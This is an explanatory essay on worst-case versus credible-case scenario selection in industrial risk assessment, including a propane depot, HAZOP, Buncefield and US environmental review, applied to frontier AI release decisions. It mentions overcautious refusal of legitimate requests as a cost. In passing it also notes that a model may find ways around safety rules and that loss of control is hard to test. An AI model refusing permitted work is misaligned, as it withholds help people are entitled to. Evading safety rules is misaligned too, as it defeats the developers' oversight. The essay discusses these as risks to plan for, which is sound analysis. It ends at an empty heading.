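# Choosing worst-case or credible-case scenarios when assessing the risk of releasing frontier AI

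## What scenarios, safety cases and capability thresholds are

Risk assessment means working out, before an accident or an attack, what could go wrong with a system, how likely it is and how much harm it would do. Nobody can analyse everything that could go wrong, so assessors have to choose what to analyse. Some start from the worst thing that could happen, however unlikely, while others start from the worst thing they think believable. The chemical and nuclear industries have decades of experience with both approaches, and the companies that build the most capable AI systems now face the same choice when they decide whether a new model is safe enough to release.

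The estimated reach of an accident can depend heavily on which scenario is chosen, as a propane depot shows. A 30,000-gallon tank, filled as far as the fire code allows, holds 111,000 pounds of propane. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Risk Management Program Guidance for Propane Storage Facilities* (2009) describes two accidents involving such a tank. In one, the tank loses all its propane and the vapour explodes, producing a pressure wave that can break windows about 2,100 feet (0.4 mile) away. In the other, a driver pulls away with the hose still attached and the hose tears. The shut-off devices work, so only the 69 pounds of propane inside the hose escape, and the same pressure reaches 175 feet.

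Suppose the nearest house is 1,000 feet from the tank. An owner who plans for the torn hose can conclude that an accident would not reach the neighbours, but one who plans for the lost tank must conclude that it would. EPA uses the lost-tank scenario, so a depot with a house inside the larger circle will usually need a prevention programme with twelve elements, including written operating procedures, staff training and a compliance audit at least every three years. If nobody is inside the circle and there has been no harmful release in the past five years, the owner need only coordinate with the local emergency services and file a short plan.

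### Scenarios, worst cases and credible cases

A scenario is a described chain of events from a cause to a harm. Haugen and Rausand's lecture slides *The Words of Risk Analysis* (Norwegian University of Science and Technology) give a typical example. Gas leaks from a pipe joint. The alarm goes off, but the shutdown system fails to cut the flow, and the gas ignites. The firefighting system puts the fire out in about an hour. Nobody is hurt, and the plant loses 20 days of production. If the firefighting system also failed, the same leak would lead to a different harm, and that would be a different scenario.

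A scenario includes assumptions about which safeguards hold and what the surroundings are like, and these can matter as much as the initial failure. NOAA's *Ask Dr. ALOHA*, a teaching example from the US ocean and weather agency, follows a consultant at a fictional water-treatment plant with one-ton chlorine tanks. In the worst case, a dangerous concentration of gas reaches 3.3 miles. For a more likely accident, the consultant asks plant managers what tends to go wrong and chooses a leaking fill valve. About 450 pounds escape in 19 minutes before the tank cools enough to stop the leak, and the gas reaches 1.1 miles. Part of the difference comes from the assumed weather. The National Safety Council's *Evaluating Chemical Hazards in the Community* (1999) explains that under EPA's rules the worst case normally has a wind of 3.4 miles per hour and very stable air. Gas disperses slowly in these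 conditions. For the leaking valve, the consultant assumes a wind of 6.7 miles per hour.

Haugen and Rausand define the worst case as the physically possible scenario with the highest consequence, whatever its likelihood. Regulators often replace this with something easier to calculate. EPA uses the loss of the largest single vessel or pipe, though its *Offsite Consequence Analysis* (2000) acknowledges that warehouse owners may well think of something bigger, such as damage to several containers at once. A regulatory "worst case" can therefore be milder than an accident an engineer would call believable.

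A credible case is a scenario that someone judges likely enough to plan for. Haugen and Rausand define the "worst credible" scenario as the most harmful one that is "considered plausible or reasonably believable", but their definition doesn't specify who makes that judgement. It may rest on expert opinion, a similar past event, or an estimated frequency. An assessor who estimates frequency can set a frequency cut-off, a yearly likelihood below which scenarios are left out of the analysis.

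Even the credible scenarios are usually too many to study one by one, so analysts often pick a small representative set to stand for the rest. A plant's design basis consists of the accidents or attacks it must be built to withstand.

### Risk as a set of triplets

The usual formal account of risk comes from Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*. They treat a risk analysis as the answer to three questions: what can happen, how likely is it, and what are the consequences if it does? Each answer is a triplet, and the risk is the whole set of them:

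R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, for i = 1, 2, …, N

Here sᵢ is a scenario, pᵢ its probability and xᵢ the damage it does. Listing the scenarios comes first because an analyst can estimate the probability and damage only of scenarios on the list. Careful estimates for those scenarios cannot make up for one that was left out.

Many people shorten this to "risk is probability times consequence", a formula Kaplan and Garrick think is misleading. Suppose a plant has a one-in-ten chance each year of an accident that kills one person, and a one-in-100,000 chance of an accident that kills 10,000. Multiplying gives 0.1 deaths a year for each. The expected loss is the sum of these products over all scenarios, so the two accidents contribute equally to it, even though hardly anyone would prepare for them in the same way.

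Their alternative is a curve. The analyst sorts the scenarios by damage and, for each level of damage, adds up the probabilities of all scenarios at least that bad:

Pᵢ = pᵢ + pᵢ₊₁ + … + p_N

If the two accidents at the invented plant are treated as mutually exclusive, the chance of at least one death in a year is 0.10001 and the chance of at least 10,000 deaths is 0.00001. The curve shows these chances separately, while the single number combines them. Because the frequencies are uncertain, Kaplan and Garrick replace the one curve with a family of curves, each drawn at a stated level of confidence. A planner who considers only the worst case looks at the far end of the curve but ignores its height there, which is the chance of at least that many deaths.

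Kaplan and Garrick also address an objection that critics had made to the Reactor Safety Study, a US government analysis of nuclear accidents published in 1975. The critics said that the list of possible scenarios is infinite, that any analysis is finite, and that the danger lies in the scenarios nobody thought of. Kaplan and Garrick agree that the list is incomplete. They propose adding one more row, s_N+1, for all "other" scenarios, and estimating its probability from the evidence as for any other row. That evidence always includes the fact that no such scenario has happened yet, since it would otherwise already be on the list. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, can then be used to calculate how much this fact should lower the estimated probability.

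The operating record may be very useful for a fleet of similar reactors that have run for many years. It is much less useful for a new kind of machine, because there are few years of operation to count and it is unclear which earlier machines resemble it. Even with a well-founded probability for "other", a designer would not know which valve to strengthen.

### Safety cases and where they came from

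A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. *The Purpose, Scope, and Content of Safety Cases* (2022), from Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation, describes its structure as a trail "from safety claims through arguments to evidence". For the propane depot, one claim might be that a torn hose will injure nobody outside the fence. The argument would be that the shut-off valves limit the release to what is in the hose, and that the blast from so little propane dies out before the fence. The evidence would be test records for the valves and a blast calculation. All of this could be sound and still not show what would happen if the tank itself failed.

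Safety cases began in British nuclear regulation. After a reactor fire at Windscale in 1957, Parliament passed the country's first Nuclear Installations Act and a nuclear inspectorate was set up, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *UK celebrates 40 years of regulation*. The Nuclear Installations Act of 1965 required every nuclear plant to have a licence, and a standard condition of the licence is an adequate safety case, as Wilkinson (2002) recounts in *Safety Cases*. An explosion at Flixborough in 1974, which killed 28 people, and a release of dioxin at Seveso in Italy two years later led to a European directive, and from 1984 British chemical manufacturers had to write safety reports on their most hazardous sites. In 1988 the Piper Alpha offshore platform was lost with 167 lives. Lord Cullen's inquiry made 106 recommendations, and the first, quoted by Thompson and Taylor (2018)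 in *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?*, was that oil and gas operators should have to submit a safety case for each offshore installation. Barrell (1992), speaking as head of the new offshore regulator in *Control of Major Hazards Offshore*, explained that the chemical reports only had to give information, whereas an offshore operator had to demonstrate that its arrangements were adequate and the regulator had to accept the demonstration.

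In this tradition, "acceptably safe" means that the operator has reduced risks to a level "as low as reasonably practicable". The operator may stop only where the cost of reducing them further is out of proportion to the risk. The scenarios therefore directly affect what gets built. Wilkinson describes an offshore operator that moved its living quarters to a separate structure, joined to the main platform by a 70-metre bridge. The operator based the bridge's length on the predicted effects of one scenario, the failure of a riser (a pipe that brings oil or gas up from the seabed).

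Researchers began to apply safety cases to advanced AI in earnest in 2024. That year, in *Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems*, Clymer and colleagues sorted the possible arguments for a system's safety into four categories: the system is unable to cause a catastrophe, control measures would prevent it from causing one, it is trustworthy despite being able to do harm, or credible AI advisers judge it safe. The UK's AI Security Institute later built on their framework in its own outline safety cases.

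### Frontier models, release and capability thresholds

A frontier AI model is a highly capable general-purpose model that matches or exceeds the most advanced models of its day. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) uses a definition of this kind. Under it, a model can stop being a frontier model without changing, when more advanced models appear. Choosing scenarios is harder for a general-purpose model than for a propane depot. A propane tank holds one substance, which can escape in a limited number of ways, whereas the same AI model may write software for one user and answer questions about viruses for the next.

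Releasing a model means letting people outside the developer use it. The developer can keep the model on its own computers and sell access, and can then monitor use, filter requests and withdraw the service. Alternatively, it can publish the weights, the numbers produced by training, which anyone with suitable hardware can use to run the model. Users can then alter the model and remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot recall the copies. A scenario in which the safeguards hold, like the one in which the hose tears but the valves work, is much harder to defend if the weights are published.

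Feakins and colleagues criticise AI safety cases for concentrating on the moment of release. They point out that an aircraft is safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, and that the absence of crashes in tests is only part of the argument. Their criticism also applies to the choice of scenarios. A safety case that covers only what happens after release leaves out theft of the weights during development and any harm the model does while only the company's own staff are using it.

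Developers of frontier models organise much of this work around capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a developer says it will add safeguards or hold back a model. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by the AI evaluation organisation METR, found that nine of the twelve companies with published safety policies used such thresholds in December 2025.

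A capability threshold depends partly on a threat model, which is an account of who or what could cause harm with or through the AI model, and by what steps. For example, if someone with basic training in biology wants to make a known pathogen but cannot get past one difficult stage of the laboratory work, the threshold marks the point at which an AI model could supply the missing help. The relevant risk is the marginal risk, meaning the risk the model adds to what people could already do with textbooks and a search engine.

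Evaluators then test whether the model has reached the threshold. They may compare its answers with those of experts, or run an "uplift" trial, in which novices attempt a task with and without the model. They also have to draw out the model's best performance, which is called elicitation, because too little effort will make a dangerous model look harmless. If the model has crossed the threshold, or the developer cannot rule that out, the developer tightens security around the weights and adds measures that stop users from reaching the dangerous ability. Most of the policies METR surveyed also give conditions for halting deployment when these safeguards are not good enough.

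Capability thresholds are based on threat models, so a risk missing from the threat models will also be missing from the thresholds and the evaluations tied to them. Biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research are the most common threat models in the policies that METR surveyed. Only some of the policies also cover large-scale manipulation of people or a model's ability to copy itself across servers. A sudden improvement in a model's ability to persuade people could therefore trigger an evaluation at one company and go unexamined at another. A safety case that rests on such thresholds supports a claim of safety only for the risks that the threat models cover.

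### Two ways to choose wrongly

An assessor can err by including scenarios that will never happen or by leaving out one that will. The first error wastes money when the depot owner pays for audits against an explosion that never happens. It can also deprive people of useful AI, since a developer may refuse a vaccine researcher's questions or hold back a model that would have done a lot of good. Assessors also have limited attention, so time spent on fanciful scenarios leaves less for likely ones.

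The second error is hard to notice because it does no harm until an accident happens. The two errors are also hard to tell apart from the accident record. Twenty years without an accident at a depot are consistent with a worst case that could never have occurred, and also with one that had a small chance of occurring every year. An assessor who shortens the list of scenarios to avoid the first error makes the second more likely, and will usually not learn whether a discarded scenario was possible.

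Sometimes someone finds the omission before it causes an accident. Wilkinson describes a 1970s platform that later took on an extra pipeline from another field. When its operator wrote a safety case, it discovered that long stretches of pressure-relief pipework had no emergency shutdown valves, and that a break there would have had major consequences. The modifications cost about £6 million.

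## Deciding what the scenarios are for

Whether to study the torn hose or the lost tank at the propane depot depends on what decision the study is for. A fire chief drawing up an evacuation plan mainly needs to know how far the harm could spread. This favours the worst case, because a plan made for the torn hose would fail if the tank were lost. The crews should still practise for the torn hose, since they are more likely to be called to that accident.

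Worst-case scenarios are also better suited to deciding where to build a hazardous facility. A tank, let alone a reactor, is very hard to move once a town has grown up around it. Valves that work today may be badly maintained in thirty years, and distance protects the neighbours even if the valves fail.

Engineers who design safeguards need detailed credible cases. A shut-off valve has to close within a certain time against a certain pressure, and an engineer can get those numbers only from a specific chain of events. EPA's worst case, in which the tank loses all its propane, has no stated cause for the engineer to work on.

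A regulator deciding whether to let a plant operate has to weigh the danger against the benefits, so it needs the whole range of scenarios and their likelihoods. Looking only at worst cases would lead it to refuse almost every hazardous plant, but ignoring them could lead it to approve a plant with a small chance of destroying a town. Residents also need to hear about both kinds of scenario and how likely each is, because the consequences alone don't let them distinguish a remote danger from a pressing one. In its accident guidance, the U.S. Department of Energy (2002) tells its staff to inform the public about the chances of foreseeable accidents as well as their consequences.

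AI developers face similar decisions. Releasing a model is like starting to operate a plant, so the developer needs to know how likely each harm is as well as how severe. Publishing the weights is more like choosing the plant's site, because the developer can't take the copies back, so severe scenarios should count for more. Choosing safeguards is design work. Someone building a filter for biology questions needs to know which stage an attacker is stuck on and what the attacker might ask. Theft of the weights is as permanent as publication, and a company has to build its defences before it knows who will attack, so it has reason to plan for a more capable thief than any it has met. Governments need to hear about severe scenarios early so they can prepare hospitals and police forces, and they need to know how likely the developer thinks those scenarios are.

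Scenarios chosen for one of these decisions can be useless for another. A list of harmful questions that users might ask is a good basis for a filter, but it doesn't help assess the danger of theft, since a thief would run the model without the filter.

### Two rules for choosing

A decision-maker with an agreed list of scenarios still needs a rule for choosing between options. Suppose a developer can publish a new model's weights, sell access to it behind safeguards, or hold it back. The developer doesn't know whether the model is harmless or would help someone carry out a serious attack. Let L(a, s) be the loss from option a if scenario s is true.

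Maximin, short for "maximise the minimum", means choosing the option with the least bad worst outcome. In terms of losses, this is the option with the smallest value of

max over s of L(a, s)

The expected-loss rule also uses p(s), the probability of each situation. It selects the option with the smallest value of

Σ p(s) × L(a, s)

In the table, p is the probability that the model is dangerous, and the losses are in arbitrary units. Holding the model back results in a loss of 10 in either situation because people go without its benefits.

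| Option | Loss if harmless | Loss if dangerous | Expected loss, p = 0.001 | Expected loss, p = 0.01 | Expected loss, p = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish the weights | 0 | 1,000 | 1.0 | 10.0 | 100.0 |
| Sell guarded access | 2 | 200 | 2.2 | 4.0 | 21.8 |
| Hold back | 10 | 10 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |

Under maximin, a developer would hold back even if the chance of danger, p, were one in a billion. Under the expected-loss rule, the developer would publish when p is below about 1 in 400, give guarded access from there up to about 1 in 25, and hold back above that. A developer who uses this second rule therefore needs at least a rough idea of p.

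Maximin needs no probabilities, so adding a scenario can change the decision even if no one has argued that the scenario is likely. Suppose someone adds the possibility that, if the developer holds back, a careless rival will win its customers and cause a disaster with a loss of 1,200. Either kind of release would have prevented this. The worst loss from holding back is now 1,200, so the maximin choice changes to guarded access, whose worst loss is 200.

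Another rule, minimax regret, compares each outcome with the best one available in the same situation and picks the option with the smallest maximum shortfall. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* illustrates it with a dying lake. Adding iron acetate might save the lake, be unnecessary or fail, and in every case it would harm some land animals. The death of the lake counts as −12 and the harm to the animals as −5. Maximin favours leaving the lake alone, because the worst outcome is then −12, compared with −17 if the chemical is added and fails. Minimax regret favours adding the chemical, because doing so could turn out at most 5 worse than doing nothing, while doing nothing could turn out 7 worse than adding it. Philosophers have defended both rules as the cautious one.

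### When maximin is reasonable

Maximin can lead to absurd choices. In another of the encyclopedia's examples, one option yields 7 or 6 and the other yields 15 or 5, depending on which of two scenarios occurs. Maximin selects the first option even if there is a 99% chance that the second would yield 15.

In 2006, the philosopher Stephen Gardiner defended maximin only when four conditions hold, drawing on John Rawls. The decision-maker has no reliable probabilities, cares little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees, would risk unacceptable outcomes by choosing anything else, and considers only realistic outcomes. *There is no core to precaution* rejects this approach, arguing that no single decision rule captures what cautious people do.

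AI release comes closest to meeting the condition about probabilities. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, point out that there is little historical data on advanced AI and that a model's internal logic comes from training, so developers have no blueprint of it. Laboratory tests also may not predict how a model will behave elsewhere. Still, developers have some information about probabilities. Touzet and colleagues describe a study that showed cybersecurity experts increasingly difficult tasks that a language model can solve, and asked how likely attackers with such a model would be to complete one step of an attack. For common harms such as fraud, developers can count incidents. The condition therefore fits an unprecedented catastrophe much better than everyday misuse.

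The condition about gains is harder to meet. One reading is that some outcomes are so bad that no gain could outweigh them. A developer might believe this of a pandemic and still care a great deal about the medicines its model could help discover. The condition is more plausible when a slightly weaker model is already on sale, since holding back the new one then gives up only the benefits it would add.

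Nearly everyone would call a man-made pandemic unacceptable, but Gardiner's argument also depends on the cautious option guaranteeing something better. A company that holds back its model guarantees little if a rival will release a similar one within months. A regulator with authority over all developers can guarantee more, so maximin may be reasonable for the regulator even when it isn't for the company.

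Because outcomes must be realistic, a developer who follows maximin still has to decide which scenarios are credible before looking for the worst of them. Hopster, writing about climate decisions, observes that scholars of precaution disagree about much but all seem to accept that a threat must be a realistic possibility. A realistic threat need not be probable, however. According to the encyclopedia, the philosopher Resnik counts a threat as plausible if there are scientific arguments for it, such as an analogy or a precedent, even when it is almost certain not to happen.

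### For and against worst-case thinking

In *Worst Cases*, the sociologist Lee Clarke (2005) objects to equating reason with attention to probabilities. Clarke accepts that people need to think about probabilities, but wants them to think about what is possible as well. In an interview about the book, Clarke gives the example of airline passengers, who know that a crash is very unlikely and also know what happens if the plane gets into serious trouble at 30,000 feet. Clarke thinks it is reasonable to worry about both. Similarly, people buy life insurance even though they will probably not die today.

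Insurance is a weaker example than it looks, because the buyer pays a known premium calculated from death rates, and nobody can calculate a premium for an AI catastrophe that way. Clarke's other main example, the flooding of New Orleans by Hurricane Katrina, has a similar weakness. Clarke calls the disaster "predictable and predicted", since engineers already had ways to keep the water out and researchers could say roughly how many residents would not leave. Officials failed to prepare for a credible case, and ordinary attention to probabilities should have been enough to make them do so.

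The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has taken positions on both sides of the debate over precaution. Hopster cites him among the critics who question whether the precautionary principle is coherent, and the encyclopedia lists him among the writers who have connected precaution with maximin. One can consistently reject a general demand for precaution and accept maximin for a few catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate. A defender of precaution can reply to the charge of incoherence that maximin compares the worst outcomes of all the options, including doing nothing, so it doesn't forbid every course of action. But even the limited use of maximin is hard to apply when either choice could lead to catastrophe, as with the careless rival.

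In *Worst-Case Thinking*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2010) gives four reasons to reject the practice. It covers only half of a cost-benefit analysis. It requires anyone who proposes an action to prove that a disaster is impossible. It can support either side of an argument. For example, a nuclear plant could melt down, but without the plant, power shortages could cause society to collapse. It also rewards ignorance, because people fill the gaps in their knowledge with whatever they can imagine.

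Schneier criticizes people who imagine the worst and then behave "as if it were a certainty", but an assessor can study a worst case without doing that. A reader who commented on Schneier's essay made a stronger reply. The reader pointed out that nobody knows the probabilities of fairly unique events, and argued that inventing them is worse than admitting ignorance. The reader's example was the elegant mathematics that banks used to price mortgage derivatives before the banking collapse. This is a good reason to distrust made-up probabilities, but it doesn't settle how much a developer should give up to avoid the worst case, which is the part of the calculation that Schneier says is missing.

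### The dispute over US environmental reviews

In 1978 the US government imposed a legal duty to analyse worst cases, then dropped it eight years later. The National Environmental Policy Act, which became law in 1970, requires federal agencies to prepare an environmental impact statement before any major action that would significantly affect the environment. Agencies must examine and disclose the harm a project would do, but the act doesn't forbid harmful projects.

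The White House's Council on Environmental Quality wrote binding rules for these statements. Its worst-case rule, since repealed (Council on Environmental Quality, 1986), applied only where information was missing. The missing fact could be essential to the decision but too expensive to obtain, or important but beyond the reach of current science. An agency that wanted to proceed anyway had to weigh the need for the project against the possible harm, analyse the worst case, and indicate how probable it was.

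*Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council and the New "Worst Case Analysis" Regulation*, a 1989 law-journal note, recounts how courts took the duty seriously. In *Sierra Club v. Sigler* (1983), environmentalists challenged permits for a supertanker port in Galveston Bay, an important nursery for fish. The Army Corps of Engineers argued that the act didn't require it to analyse the loss of a tanker's entire cargo. The court held that the council had intended exactly this kind of analysis. Another appeals court stopped herbicide spraying in Oregon forests until the government had analysed the worst case, because scientists did not know what level of exposure was safe.

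In 1983 the council proposed guidance that would have required worst-case analysis only above some initial threshold of probability. Yost (1983), who had led the drafting of the original rule, defended it in *Don't Gut Worst Case Analysis* as one for "rare but important circumstances". Others warned that a threshold would weaken the analysis of unlikely but severe harms. The council withdrew the guidance, but in 1986 it replaced the rule after concluding that worst-case analysis could "breed endless hypothesis and speculation".

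Under the 1986 rule, an agency that lacked information had to say so, explain why the information mattered, summarise the credible scientific evidence, and evaluate "reasonably foreseeable" impacts by generally accepted methods. These impacts expressly included low-probability catastrophes, provided that the analysis was supported by credible scientific evidence and was not "pure conjecture". Agencies also had to report responsible opposing views. They no longer had to state how probable the harm was, though the council encouraged them to do so where the data were reliable. The change matters most for harms that nobody has studied. A lack of knowledge had been the reason for analysing the worst case under the 1978 rule, but after 1986 an agency could leave such a harm out because it had no evidence to cite.

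The federal appeals court for the western states kept enforcing the old duty. It reasoned that the 1978 rule had only written down what earlier court decisions required, so the council couldn't abolish the duty by repealing the rule. One of its cases concerned a planned ski resort near Washington State's Methow Valley, where the Forest Service lacked the information to predict the effect on a large herd of migrating deer. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously reversed the appeals court's ruling in that case in *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989). It found that the earlier decisions had required agencies to describe impacts despite uncertainty, but not to analyze the worst case. It also accepted that the council had good reason to stop "overemphasizing highly speculative harms".

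Five weeks before the judgment, the *Exxon Valdez* had spilled over ten million gallons of oil off Alaska and overwhelmed the clean-up effort. The law-journal note cites the spill as evidence that worst-case analysis is necessary. It also argues that the council dropped the duty because it worked too well, by making agencies' favoured projects look bad and helping opponents challenge them in court. The note points out that the complaints came largely from agencies and groups that favoured development, which fits its explanation but also fits the council's. Exxon said that the spill was the first in 9,000 tanker passages. On a busy route, an accident at that rate would be reasonably foreseeable under the 1986 rule too, so the spill supports planning for severe accidents more than it supports the old wording.

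The Council on Environmental Quality no longer has any binding rules on environmental review. President Trump revoked the 1977 order behind them in January 2025, and the council removed them all, effective 11 April that year. Its *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026) made the removal final. Agencies must still consider "reasonably foreseeable" effects, because Congress wrote those words into the National Environmental Policy Act in 2023 (Scarlett, *Implementation of the National Environmental Policy Act*, 2025). But the sentence that expressly included unlikely catastrophes was in the council's regulations, so it was removed with them. Each agency now follows its own procedures, and Earthjustice, an environmental law organisation, calls the result a patchwork. Since a Supreme Court decision of May 2025, courts must also give "substantial deference"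 to each agency's choice of what to analyse.

### Five industries that use both

Under the environmental rules, worst-case analysis and credible evidence were alternatives, but other fields use both at once. Touzet and colleagues, most of whom work at the AI risk organisation SaferAI, compared nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations. They concluded in December 2025 that each field combines fixed requirements for unacceptable events with probability estimates for the wider range of risks.

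Aircraft designers, for example, must show that a plane can still climb if an engine fails at the most critical point of take-off, however rarely that happens. For other aviation hazards, international guidance provides a grid for rating their likelihood and severity. Nuclear regulators likewise require reactors to withstand a fixed list of accidents, while analysts estimate the probabilities of thousands of others.

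Financial risk assessment relies mainly on probabilities. A bank may calculate that it has a 95% chance of losing no more than $1 million in a day, but this doesn't show how much it could lose on the other 5% of days. Regulators therefore also test whether the bank could survive a specified recession or market fall. By contrast, the US Navy's submarine safety programme, SUBSAFE, certifies a submarine only on verifiable evidence, such as tests and inspections, that the hull will stay watertight and the boat can recover from flooding. It doesn't accept probability estimates for certification because nobody can verify them, though engineers have used such estimates to study fires in new lithium-ion batteries.

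The evidence is weaker than the conclusion suggests. The review by Touzet and colleagues is short, with about a page or less on each industry, and it leaves out chemical plants, where US rules also pair a worst case with a more likely accident. Its main example of a fixed element in cybersecurity is a scoring system that rates the severity of software flaws. The score largely ignores how likely anyone is to exploit a flaw, and it isn't a requirement that a system must meet. The bank tests do impose fixed scenarios, but regulators choose ones that are "severe-but-plausible", so they still have to judge what is credible. The review also doesn't show that combining the two methods made any of these industries safer than using one alone would have.

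Touzet and colleagues want the same combination for AI, and argue that the probability of some harms must be zero. None of the fixed requirements they describe achieves that. For example, an aircraft that can climb after losing one engine may still lose the other. They also acknowledge that fixed requirements are hard to write for AI. Developers can't draw up a complete and stable list of accidents for a general-purpose model, a model may find ways around safety rules, and nobody can directly test for a catastrophe such as loss of control. They therefore call for research into AI systems that developers can prove are safe. Without such proofs, a developer can still require its safeguards to hold in a fixed set of scenarios, but it has much less reason than an aircraft designer to trust that the set includes the failures that matter.

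## Listing what could go wrong

Assessors can judge only the scenarios on their list, so they need a thorough way to build it. Engineers at chemical plants review the process piece by piece, read the records of past accidents, and draw diagrams that connect causes to consequences.

### How chemical plants build the list

The best-known structured review is HAZOP, short for hazard and operability study. A team of designers, operators and maintenance staff divides the plant into small sections, such as one pipe and the tank it fills, and states what should happen in each. The team then combines a guide word such as "no", "more", "less" or "reverse" with a property such as flow, pressure or level. For each combination, it asks what could cause the deviation, what would follow and what would prevent it. For "reverse flow", the team has to consider a pump that stops and lets liquid run back, even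 if none of them has ever seen it happen.

Here is one line from an invented HAZOP of a tank that receives petrol from a pipeline.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Intention | Fill the tank and stop below its safe maximum |
| Deviation | More level |
| Cause | The gauge sticks while pumping continues |
| Consequence | Petrol overflows from the roof vents and catches fire |
| Safeguards | High-level alarms; a separate switch that closes the inlet valve |
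| Action | Check whether the alarms depend on the gauge; confirm that the switch works again after each test |

The action matters because alarms that rely on a stuck gauge will never sound. The consequence is the weak point of this line. The guide words help the team identify the overflow, but not what the overflowing petrol will do, so if everyone expects a fire, the team will write "fire".

A HAZOP usually considers one deviation at a time, so analysts use diagrams to study combinations. A fault tree starts from the accident and works backwards. For the tank to overflow, pumping must continue, the gauge must stick and the switch must fail. An event tree starts from the overflow and works forwards. If the vapour ignites at once, the spilled petrol burns as a pool fire. If it ignites later, a cloud of vapour may burn or explode. If it never ignites, the petrol may still pollute the ground.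 Accident records can reveal outcomes that the team wouldn't have imagined, if somebody investigated the accidents properly and the team reads the findings.

### The British inspectors' test

Inspectors from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, assess the safety reports that hazardous chemical sites must submit. Under HSE's *Safety Report Assessment Guide* for highly flammable liquids, a site has to cover "all potential major accidents" in its report and select "a representative and sufficient set" of them to analyse.

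The operator therefore has to name every major accident but can work out the consequences for a smaller group. If six failures would release liquid at a similar rate and cause similar fires, the operator only has to describe the consequences of one, though it should still assess how likely the others are. Two equal leaks in different places may need separate treatment, for instance if one is among closely packed pipes where the vapour could explode.

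HSE gives an example of a report that fails because it doesn't identify the catastrophic failure of a vessel and the loss of everything inside. The operator then has to provide more information. The same example appears in the version of HSE's *Safety Report Assessment Guide* for liquefied petroleum gas, which includes propane. An operator of a large propane site who described the torn hose but left out the loss of the tank would therefore fail.

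Nobody can prove that a list contains all potential accidents, so inspectors look closely at how the operator produced it. HSE accepts a HAZOP, or a methodical review of the hazards in each part of the plant. A bare list may be enough at a site that poses little danger to its neighbours. Inspectors should assume that any container can fail and release its contents. They also shouldn't let an operator assume a smaller accident because a shutdown system would cut it short, since that system may fail. Operators may leave out a few very unlikely events, such as meteor strikes, but must justify any rule they use to exclude them.

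### The Buncefield explosion

Buncefield was a large fuel depot beside an industrial estate in Hemel Hempstead, north of London. HSE advised the local councils on what people could safely build nearby. The Buncefield Major Incident Investigation Board reported in July 2006 that HSE had based this advice on a "worst credible scenario" of a major pool fire. From 1983, councils had to consult HSE about most new building within 250 metres of the site. HSE reduced the distance to 190 metres in 1996 and to 185 metres in 2001.

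These calculations would have passed the test that the report failed. Since 1996 HSE had assumed that a tank could fail suddenly and that the petrol would surge over the bund, the wall built around the tanks to hold spills. In 2001 its worst case was the catastrophic failure of the largest petrol tank.

On the evening of 10 December 2005, a pipeline began to deliver unleaded petrol to Tank 912, which held 6 million litres. The gauge stuck at about 3 a.m. the next morning, as it had done intermittently since August. Its three alarms depended on the same reading, so none of them sounded. A separate switch should have shut off the flow, but it also failed. *Buncefield*, an account by the Competent Authority, the two agencies that jointly regulated the site, attributes this to a missing padlock, which was needed to hold the switch's test lever in the working position. The installers thought the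 padlock was only there to prevent tampering and didn't fit it.

By about 5.37 a.m. petrol was pouring from the vents in the tank's roof. It struck a plate and a stiffening ring on the way down and broke into droplets, which helped its lighter components evaporate. The bund could hold liquid but not vapour. In the still air the vapour cloud spread until it was about 360 metres across and covered part of a neighbouring car park. Tanker drivers and passers-by noticed it and warned the staff. At 6.01 someone pressed the fire alarm button, which also started the fire-water pump, and a spark from the pump probably ignited the cloud.

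The explosion and fire engulfed more than 20 tanks and injured over 40 people. The fire burned for five days, and fuel and firefighting foam seeped into the groundwater. Nobody died, but the estate would have been much busier on a weekday. Just over 250,000 litres had escaped, about 4% of what the tank could hold. HSE had planned for the largest possible spill, but a much smaller spill by a different route caused an accident it hadn't planned for.

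### Why nobody had planned for the explosion

Experts thought that petrol vapour burning in the open could do little damage by pressure. Hot gases trapped in a closed building raise the pressure until something breaks, but outdoors they can expand freely. A flame outdoors can still speed up if it passes through obstacles such as dense pipework, which make the gas turbulent, but there was little pipework around the car parks at Buncefield.

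A standard method would have predicted a pressure of 20 to 50 millibars in those car parks, enough to break windows and damage some ceilings. The Buncefield Major Incident Investigation Board put the actual pressure at 700 to 1,000 millibars, which can destroy any unreinforced building. The experts the board asked to explain the difference thought trees and undergrowth along a lane might have accelerated the flame. The board's *Explosion Mechanism Advisory Group report* of August 2007 still gave no single explanation that fitted all the evidence, and it concluded that no hazard assessment before the accident would have anticipated such a severe explosion.

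That is a fair defence against the charge that planners should have predicted the explosion's violence, but a weaker one for leaving the explosion out. The board soon learned of seven broadly similar explosions between 1962 and 1999, though it had at first accepted the common view among British experts that the event was unprecedented. Four of the seven, in Newark, Naples, Jacksonville and Laem Chabang in Thailand, happened after a petrol tank was overfilled. The board warned that some of these sites had more obstacles than Buncefield, and that nobody seemed to have investigated the explosions thoroughly. Even so, a HAZOP team that knew of them could have listed an explosion as a possible consequence of "more level".

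Listing the explosion might not have changed the planning advice, because HSE would have calculated a weak blast with the standard method and could still have treated the pool fire as the greater danger. The method and the assumptions about weather also had to improve. British and US regulators later found, in HSE's *Review of vapour cloud explosion incidents*, that a high proportion of large vapour cloud explosions happen when there is little or no wind. British safety reports commonly assume winds of 2 and 5 metres per second, and HSE now warns inspectors that these may not cover the full range of consequences.

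### What the regulators changed

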